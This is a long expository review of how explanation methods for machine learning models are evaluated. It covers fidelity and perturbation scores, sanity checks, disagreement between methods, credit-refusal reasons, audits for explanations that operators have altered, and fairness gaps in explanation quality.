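Velmurugan and colleagues trained decision trees on six tabular datasets, three for classification and three for regression, and explained the trees with LIME and SHAP. They counted the features on the decision path as the correct explanation and left them unweighted, which avoids the problem with impurity. Recall was the share of path features that an explanation ranked highly, and precision was the share of an explanation's top features that were on the path.

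They then calculated two perturbation scores for the same trees. Each explanation implies a range of values for its important features. The first score replaces those features with random values from inside the range and is high if the output barely changes. The second uses values just outside the range and is high if the output changes a lot.

For the three trees that predicted numbers, both LIME and SHAP got exactly 1 on the first score and exactly 0 on the second, although their explanations were not equally good. On the data about students' results, SHAP's recall was 0.99 and LIME's was 0.80. Velmurugan and colleagues think the changes were probably too small to move any input to a different leaf, so the output would have stayed the same whatever the explanation named. The scores were just as uninformative for larger models made of 100 trees.

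The results for classes were more encouraging. LIME and SHAP differed clearly in both recall and precision on two of the three data sets, diabetes and income. On both, the method with higher precision did better on the first perturbation score, and the method with higher recall did better on the second. Two data sets are too few to establish a pattern, and the recall figures make both methods look better than they are. For the tree that predicted house prices, the procedure compares the path with about two thirds of all the features, so a random ranking would have an expected recall of about 0.67, while LIME and SHAP scored 0.88.

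### What remains wrong with the scores

The drop in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' best evidence against the scores, since they built the explanations in the same way for both sets. They attribute the drop to unnatural inputs, because blacking out part of a texture creates an image unlike any in the training data, while blacking out part of a black background changes nothing. That may well be the cause, but blacking out texture also changes many more pixels, which gives the tree more chances to switch branches. The two sets also used different trees, one of which had to find shapes against a varied background.

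Whatever the cause, the drop is a problem for anyone who uses these scores on an opaque model. An evaluator who gets a correlation of 0.30 can't tell whether the explanation is wrong, its numbers are in the wrong units, or no list of numbers could have scored much better. For infidelity, an evaluator can calculate the lowest value that any attribution could reach on the same perturbations and report it alongside the explanation's score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't do this, and neither do most users of the score.

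Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't depend on their weights. Many classifiers have a class for everything that fits nowhere else. Damaging an image that is already in that class usually leaves it there, so removing the features an explanation names changes nothing, whichever features they are. A scan that a model labels "healthy" is a likely example.

They also scored only one explanation per image and never a wrong one, so the results don't show whether the correct explanation would have scored higher than a random one. When choosing between explanation methods, this matters more than whether the correct explanation scores 1. *F-Fidelity* (2024) tests scores on sets of explanation methods whose correct order is known beforehand, measuring how closely each score reproduces that order. The score it proposes did better than existing ones on images, time series and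 text.

### Coefficients as the correct explanation

The *OpenXAI* benchmark allows a similar comparison on transparent models, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated both agreement with the correct explanation and perturbation scores. The correct explanation is again a logistic regression's list of coefficients, and the perturbation scores are the two prediction gaps. These are the averages over 1,000 people for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year:

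| Explanation | Feature agreement with the coefficients | Gap on important features (high is best) | Gap on unimportant features (low is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.924 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| SHAP | 0.363 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Random numbers | 0.188 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

The correct explanation scored far better than random numbers on both gaps, but LIME scored slightly better still, even though it disagreed with some of the coefficients. On the home-equity credit, diabetes and heart disease data, LIME's scores equalled those of the coefficients to three decimal places, though its explanations again didn't match them perfectly. The gaps can separate good explanations from bad ones here, but not the correct explanation from close alternatives.

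One possible reason for LIME's lead is that the income data include yes-or-no features, which the test flips at random. A logistic regression's probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so a flip can change it by less than the coefficient suggests.

The gaps also have no natural maximum. The explanations that matched the coefficients scored 0.124 on important features in the income data, 0.076 in the home-equity data, 0.042 in the heart data and 0.021 in the diabetes data. All were correct by the benchmark's standard. The scores differ because the models and data differ, so judging them against a fixed target of 1 would have wrongly marked all four as poor.

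Agreement between the two kinds of score is weaker support than it seems, because both favour slopes over contributions such as SHAP's. Integrated Gradients usually reports contributions too, but Agarwal and colleagues turned off the step that multiplies its result by the input, so it reported average slopes. With that step on, it would have ranked the features in the same order as the method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which scored only 0.359 on feature agreement.

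Other benchmarks take the correct explanation from synthetic data instead of the model. A designer decides which features determine the label, trains a model and expects explanations to name those features. This assumes that an accurate model uses the intended features, according to DFKI's catalogue. Agarwal and colleagues show how the assumption can fail. If features A and B determine the label and C and D are correlated with them, a model can predict well from C and D, and an explanation that correctly names C and D will be marked wrong. To prevent this, they designed synthetic data with independent features and proved that the most accurate model on such data uses the intended ones. The proof doesn't cover less accurate models, and the two they trained on these data were right 82% and 90% of the time.

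### Networks with weights set by hand

A designer can avoid that assumption by setting the model's weights by hand, as researchers have done with small language models. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 graph neural networks built this way, each of which detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. The networks needed no training and made no mistakes in tests on millions of real molecules.

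The correct explanation is the set of all atoms that belong to any occurrence of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues prove that it gets the best possible result on the probability versions of fidelity plus and fidelity minus. If f(G) is the network's output for a molecule G that contains the motif, then:

fidelity plus = f(G) − f(G without the motif atoms) = 1 − 0 = 1

fidelity minus = f(G) − f(the motif atoms alone) = 1 − 1 = 0

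No explanation can score higher, because the network only returns 0 or 1 for a real molecule or a part of one. This case has two advantages that the trees lacked. The scores test the same claim that the explanation makes, that these atoms are what the network detects, which is why the proof works. And in these networks, setting all of an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing it, because the atom then neither sends nor receives any signal.

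Explanations other than the correct one can also get top marks. If the motif occurs once, naming any one of its atoms gives a fidelity plus of 1, because removing that atom breaks the motif. In that case, the explanations with perfect results on both scores are exactly those that include the whole motif, and the correct one is the smallest of them. An evaluator who also rewards small explanations will therefore pick the correct one.

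This no longer works if the motif occurs twice. Suppose each copy has five atoms and the copies share none. The correct explanation contains all ten atoms, but all of one copy plus one atom of the other is enough for perfect results. Keeping those six atoms preserves a complete motif, and removing them breaks both copies. Matuszek and colleagues consider such an explanation unintuitive, but fidelity plus, fidelity minus and size together would rank it above the correct one.

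The scores can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones for molecules that lack the motif. The network returns 0 for the whole molecule and for every part of it, so every explanation has a fidelity plus and a fidelity minus of 0. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the same problem for catch-all classes. For these molecules, Matuszek and colleagues instead check that no atom's attribution stands out from the rest.

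For molecules with the motif, an explanation method is scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen motif atom a higher number than a randomly chosen other atom. If the AUROC is 1, some cut-off separates the motif atoms from the others exactly, and the atoms above it get perfect results on both fidelity scores. But a user who doesn't know the motif won't know which cut-off to use.

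Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two alternative final steps, which make the same decisions but calculate the output differently. The proof covers only the step that returns 0 or 1. The other step's output is unbounded, and in one molecule a carbon atom outside the motif raised it. Keeping only the motif can then lower the output, so the correct explanation of the decision may not get a perfect fidelity minus score. The final step also affected how well Integrated Gradients performed. It had a perfect AUROC on every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 motifs with the output of 0 or 1, but for only one motif with the unbounded output.

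One of its remaining failures shows how much the correct explanation depends on which inputs are considered. In a molecule containing the fourth motif, Integrated Gradients gave a carbon atom outside the motif a higher number than two atoms inside it. Removing that carbon doesn't change the network's decision, so the atom is irrelevant by the benchmark's standard. But Integrated Gradients scales all the atoms' features gradually from zero to their actual values, and the network has separate circuits for a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours and one with four. When Matuszek and colleagues scaled only that carbon's features part of the way, the output fell to 0. The carbon therefore does affect the network's output for such an input, although the input doesn't correspond to a real molecule.

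## What if the reference is wrong or cannot be computed?

The explanation fidelity score depends on the reference method, and several methods can be correct about the same model. For score = 2a + b at the input a = 1, b = 4, an evaluator could defend either the slopes (2, 1) or the contributions from zero (2, 4) as the reference:

| Explanation | Score with slopes as reference | Score with contributions as reference |
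|---|---|---|
| Slopes (2, 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Contributions (2, 4) | −0.34 | 1 |

Each list gets a perfect score against itself and a poor one against the other, so the choice of reference determines which list scores higher. Averaging the two columns wouldn't make the comparison fair. The lists are 3 apart whichever one is the reference, but the formula divides that distance by the length of the reference, which is 2.24 for the slopes and 4.47 for the contributions. The slopes have the better average, 0.66 against 0.33, only because their numbers are smaller. If the evaluator measured b in units ten times as large, b would be 0.4 and its slope 10, while its contribution would still be 4. The contributions would then have the better average, 0.71 against 0.33.

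An evaluator needs another reason to prefer one reference, such as evidence that its method describes models accurately, or a purpose that calls for slopes or for contributions.

### Randomisation checks

The sanity checks that Grad-CAM passed come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, who tested explanation methods for image classifiers in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. They also trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which image. If an explanation stays the same after either change, it can't be describing what the original network learned.

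The slope and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when researchers randomised the network's layers, so both methods passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative slopes as it works backwards through the network, failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop's heatmaps showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. A heatmap that traces a bird can therefore look like a sensible explanation of "bird" whatever the network does.

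Results were mixed for methods that report contributions. After randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the bird, and ranking the pixels by the size of their attributions gave a similar order. But the signs of the attributions became random, and a correlation that included the signs fell to zero almost at once.

A linear model shows why. Random weights give it random slopes, but its contributions also depend on the input, which hasn't changed. Suppose we replace the small model's weights, 2 and 1, with two random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero. Because b is four times as large as a, its contribution is still larger in size 84% of the time. The contributions are correct every time, yet they look insensitive to the model. Like the choice of reference in the first table, the check can favour slopes over contributions when both are right.

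In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the check's result also depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a correct heatmap would highlight it in both cases. They designed tasks without this problem, including one where each picture combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon. Only the object from the espresso's group determined the label. Guided Backprop's heatmaps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Guided Backprop passed the check, as did plain slopes, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate explanation methods.

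A useless method can also pass. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a common measure of similarity between heatmaps is close to its minimum when the maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random noise would do extremely well. They add that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. When they randomised one late layer of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

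Binder and colleagues also ran a perturbation test that blurred the highest-ranked parts of each image. Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain slopes and Integrated Gradients, reversing their ranking in the randomisation checks. They acknowledge that blurred images are somewhat unnatural, so this result doesn't vindicate Guided Backprop. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether an explanation depends on the weights.

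Recent guidance mostly gives randomisation checks that limited role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, asks researchers for the result of a randomisation check and, separately, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Lago and colleagues include randomisation among their fidelity tests, but they also look at how it affects the model's accuracy. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again finds that slopes and Grad-CAM are among the methods most sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, but warns that this sensitivity doesn't make them faithful.

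### Heatmaps over parts the model cannot see

Grad-CAM can depend on a network's weights and still be wrong about what the network uses. A convolutional network turns an image into maps that each record where some visual pattern occurs, and its later layers calculate class scores from those maps. Grad-CAM measures how strongly a class score responds to each position in a map, averages those responses into one weight for the whole map, and adds up the weighted maps.

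The averaging causes the error. Suppose a map has two positions, top and bottom, and the pattern occurs equally strongly at both, with a value of 1. The later layers give the top position a weight of 1 and the bottom one a weight of 0. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM returns (0.5, 0.5) when the correct contributions are (1, 0).

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this error in a realistic network. They cut the connections from the lower part of the final maps before training, so the network could not use the bottom 24% of any image. It still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with its connections intact. They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the bottom 24% and another of the same class above it.

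Each heatmap's score is the vector length of its hidden part divided by the vector length of the whole heatmap. The correct score is 0%, and a heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other.

This error would also distort fidelity scores. Suppose someone blanks out only the hidden strip of a Grad-CAM heatmap, which makes it more accurate. If the original heatmap is the reference, the distance is the length of the blanked part, so the corrected heatmap scores 1 minus the ratio above, or 0.77 on average for the first set. Adding random noise of up to 25%, as in the deception experiments, gives an average score of at least 0.86, so the correction would lower the score more than the noise would.

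A related method, HiResCAM, weights each position separately, and it highlighted nothing in the hidden strip. But it also left the bottom 61% of every image blank, including a large area that the network could use, so it would be a flawed reference too.

Schneider and colleagues used Grad-CAM on text, where nobody has run this experiment in the same form. Text networks often keep only the strongest response of each pattern detector. If theirs did, Grad-CAM could have assigned relevance to words that had no effect on the decision.

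### Disagreement between popular methods

The choice of reference matters partly because popular explanation methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found when they compared six of them on tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words (a rank agreement below 0.1). For a neural network that sorted criminal defendants into risk groups using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.

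Some of this disagreement arises because some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions. On the tabular data, plain slopes consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed, though both could be right, as in the small model.

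That can't be the whole explanation. On the news articles, KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4, even though several of them also output contributions. The unit of explanation also matters. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on patches of photographs, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. In a separate study, about two dozen people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An evaluator who picks a reference method by habit is also choosing arbitrarily.

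*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. For such a model, the choice of reference would affect the scores less. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and retraining doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of reference when evidence about the methods does not. American lenders who refuse credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons for a scoring system's decision must "relate only to those factors actually scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

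In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had explained these duties for complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give accurate reasons remains. A notice that lists income as a reason violates this duty if the model never used income, even if income predicts the model's decisions well.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed for choosing the reasons in the notice. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. The score is the log-odds of default, which rises with the probability that the applicant won't repay. The procedure switches the factors from the profile's values to the applicant's one at a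 time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages.

The result depends on the approved profile. Suppose the small model, 2a + b, gives an applicant's log-odds of default, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 3. The applicant with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 6.

| Approved profile | Profile's score | Contributions of a and b | Main reason for refusal |
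|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | (2, 4) | b |
| a = 0, b = 3 | 3 | (2, 1) | a |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 3 | (0, 3) | b |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because a notice should show where the application fell short of approval. The procedure allows such a profile, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a favourable one, at the 75th percentile for every feature.

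The argument is reasonable, but the law doesn't settle the question. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or just above the passing score, which supports Shanklin and colleagues. The other uses the average among all applicants, which may be far from the threshold. Even using a profile exactly at the threshold allows more than one answer, because the last two rows of the table both score 3 but give different reasons.

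The examples do support using contributions rather than slopes. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the gap between an applicant's points on a factor and the average is that factor's contribution, measured from the average. A slope would show how much the factor counts in general, even if this applicant did well on it.

The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. A delinquency (missed payment) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

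| Factor | Drop in log-odds if corrected alone | Contribution under the bank's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. An applicant who needed a drop of 3.5 for approval could get it by correcting the credit history or the utilisation alone, but not by correcting just one of the two named reasons. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. When the bank's contributions are the reference, the drops in the middle column score only 0.41 for fidelity, although they are correct and arguably more useful.

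Ranking factors by what happens when the applicant corrects one alone can also leave out factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as either word was for the first "dull" and "lifeless" classifier, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons but doesn't define how to rank joint effects, and lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted. A perfect score against the bank's procedure would therefore show only that a notice follows the procedure.

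### What an outsider can detect

A refused applicant can't compute any of these reference explanations without access to the model. LIME and SHAP need the model's outputs for many altered inputs, and Grad-CAM needs its internal weights. An outsider may have only a set of inputs and the decisions and explanations the operator reported for them.

Even a collection that covered every input wouldn't expose the operator described earlier, who reverses every decision and gives matching explanations. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a similar result holds for explanations with every sign reversed. Their proof about reversed decisions assumes that the observer doesn't independently know the right answers. That assumption fails for film reviews, because anyone who can read them would soon notice that the labels were reversed. A bank's decisions are harder to check, because nobody finds out whether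 a refused applicant would have repaid.

Schneider and colleagues also prove that comparing explanations can reveal an omission. Suppose two job applications differ only in gender, the model accepts one and rejects the other, and both explanations give gender a relevance of zero. Gender must have affected the decision, so at least one explanation has wrongly left it out.

Failing the test shows that an explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. If the model's output moves in steps, its slopes can be zero for both applications even though gender decides the outcome. An honest operator who reports those slopes would fail the test.

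Such pairs are also rare in ordinary records. With 30 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, there are about a billion possible applications. Among 1,000 random ones, the chance of finding any pair that differs only in gender is about 1 in 2,000. Such pairs should be more common among real applicants, who resemble each other more than random ones do. An auditor who can submit applications can create a pair much more easily by changing the gender on a real application and submitting both versions.

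Even with queries, an auditor can miss a false explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who gives a false reason for turning someone away. They prove that a service can hide a discriminatory feature from a user who sees a single explanation, and calculate that a user who compares several has little chance of noticing in practical settings. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studies auditors or groups of users who pool their queries and check the answers for consistency. The number of queries they need can be impractically large, particularly when the model has many features. If each explanation covers only a small region of inputs, two queries seldom fall in the same region, so the auditor rarely has explanations to compare.

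### Stand-in models

Schneider and colleagues propose two checks for outsiders who can't query the model. Both begin by training stand-in models on the reported decisions, much as researchers sometimes use an open language model in place of a closed one. The outsider can then run the reference method on the stand-ins and see whether the operator's explanations look unusual compared with the ones it produces.

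The ConsistencyChecker compares the explanations directly. For each feature of each input, it averages the relevance values from all the stand-ins. It then calculates how far a model's explanations are from these averages:

s = average over inputs and features of (relevance − average relevance among the stand-ins)²

If s is much larger for the operator's explanations than for the stand-ins' explanations, the operator may have altered its explanations. The check uses a normal distribution to turn the gap into a probability, and a low probability is grounds for suspicion. With 35 stand-ins, the published formula for the distribution's spread gives about a sixth of the standard deviation, which would make most honest models look suspicious. The formula is probably a misprint, because a spread that small would probably have exposed the small alterations that the check missed.

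The UsefulnessChecker trains a classifier on the operator's explanations and treats them as suspicious if the classifier reproduces the decisions unusually badly. However, its classifiers tended not to use the relevance values in the explanations.

The experiments used film reviews from IMDB and scientific abstracts from Web of Science in seven categories. The original networks classified 87% of the reviews and 75% of the abstracts correctly. Schneider and colleagues trained 35 stand-ins, varying the number of layers, the layer sizes and the share of the training data, from a third to all of it. They altered explanations by adding proportional noise of up to k, or by setting the relevance of chosen words to zero.

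When noise was added to the explanations, the checks caught every altered model on the film reviews at k = 0.8 but missed at least one at lower levels. Explanations with that much noise still have an average fidelity score of at least 0.54, so an operator could distort the numbers considerably with little risk of detection. On the abstracts, the checks needed somewhat more noise to catch every altered model. Omissions were easier to catch, and the ConsistencyChecker reliably found even small ones.

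A short calculation shows why small amounts of noise escape. If a feature's true relevance is r and the stand-ins' average is m, noise of up to k makes the expected squared distance:

(r − m)² + r²k²/3

The first term is present even when the operator is honest, because the stand-ins never match the deployed model exactly. It is 1 when r = 4 and m = 3. Noise adds an easily missed 0.33 at k = 0.25 and 3.41 at k = 0.8. Squaring also makes an operator who hides one important word easier to catch than one who hides several minor words with the same total relevance.

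Detection gets harder as the stand-ins differ more from each other. It was easier when they differed only in their training data than when their designs varied too, so an outsider who knows the deployed model's design has an advantage.

Schneider and colleagues also trained detectors on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. The detectors were right more than 90% of the time when the alterations were large enough, but rarely more than 60% when they were very small, compared with 50% for guessing. Few outsiders could use this approach because someone has to label the examples.

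Both stand-in checks have a more basic weakness. A stand-in may match the model's predictions but not its reasoning. DFKI's catalogue recommends testing for this by comparing explanations of the two models. An outsider can't do this, because the only explanations of the deployed model are the ones being checked. If the model uses only "dull" and the stand-ins also use "lifeless", an accurate explanation of the model would look unusual beside theirs.

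An operator could also exploit this gap. Suppose a hiring model uses gender, but its decisions can be predicted almost as well without it. The operator could train a second model without gender and publish explanations of that one. The outsider's stand-ins would vary in how much they used gender, so explanations that omit it might not stand out. The checks also can't reveal whether the operator misreported the model's decisions, because the stand-ins learn from whatever decisions the operator reports.

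### Access for auditors

Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model. An auditor could then run the reference method on the deployed model and compare the result with the published explanation. The auditor would not have to train stand-ins or guess whether a difference came from deception or from a stand-in that imitated the model poorly. Bhattacharjee's result supports this recommendation, since it suggests that for complex models, individual decisions and explanations may never give users enough information to rule out invented reasons.

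The main objection to full access is that it would reveal far more about a model than truthful explanations do. But an auditor can be bound to secrecy in a way that the public can't, so confidentiality is a reason to restrict who gets access and what they may publish. Stand-ins miss much of the deception that access would expose, so confidentiality isn't a good reason to rely on them instead.

Access to the model doesn't make the reference method accurate. An auditor who ran Grad-CAM on the network with the hidden strip would reproduce an operator's unaltered heatmaps exactly, including their errors. Access is more useful if the auditor also tests the model directly, for example by changing an applicant's gender and recording the new decision, because that test doesn't depend on any explanation method.

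The auditor must also be sure they are examining the right model. Comparing its outputs with past decisions would catch a crude substitution, but two networks with identical outputs can have different Grad-CAM explanations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work in which researchers retrained networks to make Grad-CAM's heatmaps unreliable. An operator could do the same before handing over the model, so the auditor would need a secure record of the version that made the decisions.

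## Can an explanation with high fidelity still mislead?

An auditor with the right model and an accurate reference method could still approve an explanation that misleads readers. Readers may mistake a description of the model for a description of the world. They may belong to a group for which the explanations are unusually bad, or learn only a small part of how the model works. They may also accept a wrong decision because the reasons for it look right.

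### Close to the model, far from the world

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. Someone who wanted to know what drives insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and read that formula.

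On the training data, a linear surrogate can at best equal the directly fitted formula, which is the linear formula closest to the costs there. The size of the shortfall is more surprising. If all these figures came from the same data and both formulas were the best possible fits, the 0.11 difference between their R² values would be the share of the variation in costs that a linear correction could remove from the network's errors. Those errors amount to only 0.13 of the variation, so the correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would normally have found such an easy improvement, so imitating the network probably loses less accuracy than these figures suggest.

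A second experiment used Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and also tested them on the top and bottom 10%.

| Homes tested | R² between surrogate and network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% by income | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

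The errors are root-mean-square errors in predicting prices. Fidelity stayed the same at the top, where the network's error rose by almost 80%, and fell sharply at the bottom, where the network did nearly as well as before. A fidelity of 0.65 isn't high, but the pattern shows that a steady fidelity score is not evidence that the model still works on new data.

### Averages that hide a group

A fidelity score is usually an average over many people, and explanations may be consistently worse for some of them. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in four data sets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, and explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and an additive model. They measured fidelity as agreement with the model's predictions. The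 table shows how many percentage points below average fidelity was for the group with the lowest fidelity, for the neural networks only.

| People | Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Intensive-care patients | Death | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
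| Criminal defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Overall fidelity was above 84% throughout, but with an average of 84% and a gap of 21.4 points, the explanations would match the model for only about 63% of the worst-served group. The gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, at no more than 3.7 points.

The group with the lowest explanation fidelity can be the majority. In the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the sex with the lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must have made up about two thirds of the people, so it was men, the larger group in these data.

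SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but invented attributions with the same totals would have had no gap either. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

They also proved that a surrogate can misstate how unequally a model treats two groups. Write f for the model's output and g for the surrogate's:

surrogate's group difference − model's group difference = average of (g − f) in group 1 − average of (g − f) in group 2

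The proof only requires writing g as f plus an error and averaging over each group. The errors keep their signs, so equal fidelity in both groups is not enough to prevent the problem. Suppose a bank's surrogate refuses 5% of men whom the model approves, and approves 5% of women whom the model refuses:

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
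| Approved by the surrogate | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Agreement between the two | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The surrogate has high fidelity for both sexes and hides half of the disparity.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on data about German credit applicants, students' grades and criminal defendants, comparing groups by sex or race. Their main fidelity score was the prediction gap on unimportant features. On this score, the groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 combinations of data, model and method, and 7 of the 11 involved a neural network. The tables give only the significance of these differences, and the charts show their sizes.

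This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the size of a change in output depends on the model as well as the explanation. The same noise can move one group's outputs further even if both groups have equally good explanations. Dai and colleagues also compared explanations of logistic regressions with the regressions' weights, and found significant differences between groups in 2 of 18 cases, when about one would be expected by chance. Both cases involved methods that usually report contributions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Contributions depend on feature values as well as weights, so two groups with different feature values can get different scores even when every contribution is right.

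Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, partly avoided this difficulty by using pairs of sentences that differed only in their gendered words, such as "she" and "he". They tested six attribution methods on five language models and found significant gender differences in scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The differences persisted in models trained only on balanced data, so the researchers attribute them mainly to the explanation methods.

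Elsewhere, the cause often seems to be that groups have different feature values. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) simulated several possible causes and measured LIME's fidelity. Gaps between groups were much larger when a group's data changed between training and testing, or when the link between its features and outcomes changed, than when the group was small or the model lacked a relevant variable. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found something similar in explanations written by language models. The models made the same kinds of error for every group, but certain feature values triggered the errors, and those values were more common in some groups.

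Attempts to close the gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong, which reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the training data for decision trees mostly didn't help.

It is also unclear how much harm the gaps do. In a simulation of law school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants, or about one in 300. They took their assumptions about how explanations influence people from studies of a different task, and they say only studies with real decision-makers could confirm the effect.

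### True statements that reveal little

An explanation can be true of a model and still leave out most of how it works. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) designed explanations that do this, so that lenders could give applicants true reasons without helping competitors copy the model.

One method explains decisions by models made of rules, which refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Under this method, an explanation is faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that the applicant met, even if it also contains other conditions that are true of the applicant. For example, if the rule is "income below $5,000", the explanation can be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation applies to as few people as possible.

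In tests on three credit data sets, the model refused every applicant who matched one of these explanations. LIME explanations, rewritten as rules, wrongly implied a refusal for 3% to 20% of the applicants the model accepted. Someone trying to copy the model also learned little from the faithful explanations. In some tests, the copy was hardly better than one built from the decisions alone.

That is good for the lender, but the explanation could easily mislead an applicant. A 20-year-old might wait a year and apply again, although the lender's rule never mentioned age. The conditions in the explanation are sufficient for refusal, but the age condition isn't necessary. Zhong and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule into two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everybody older, without changing any decision. This shows that the explanation agrees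 with the model's behaviour, but not that age played any part in the refusal. A lender who named age for this reason would probably break the American requirement that reasons relate only to factors actually scored.

The explanation may also omit a second rule that would reject the applicant, such as one against unemployed applicants. A higher income then wouldn't be enough for approval. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, which prevents a false belief but doesn't tell the applicant what else to change.

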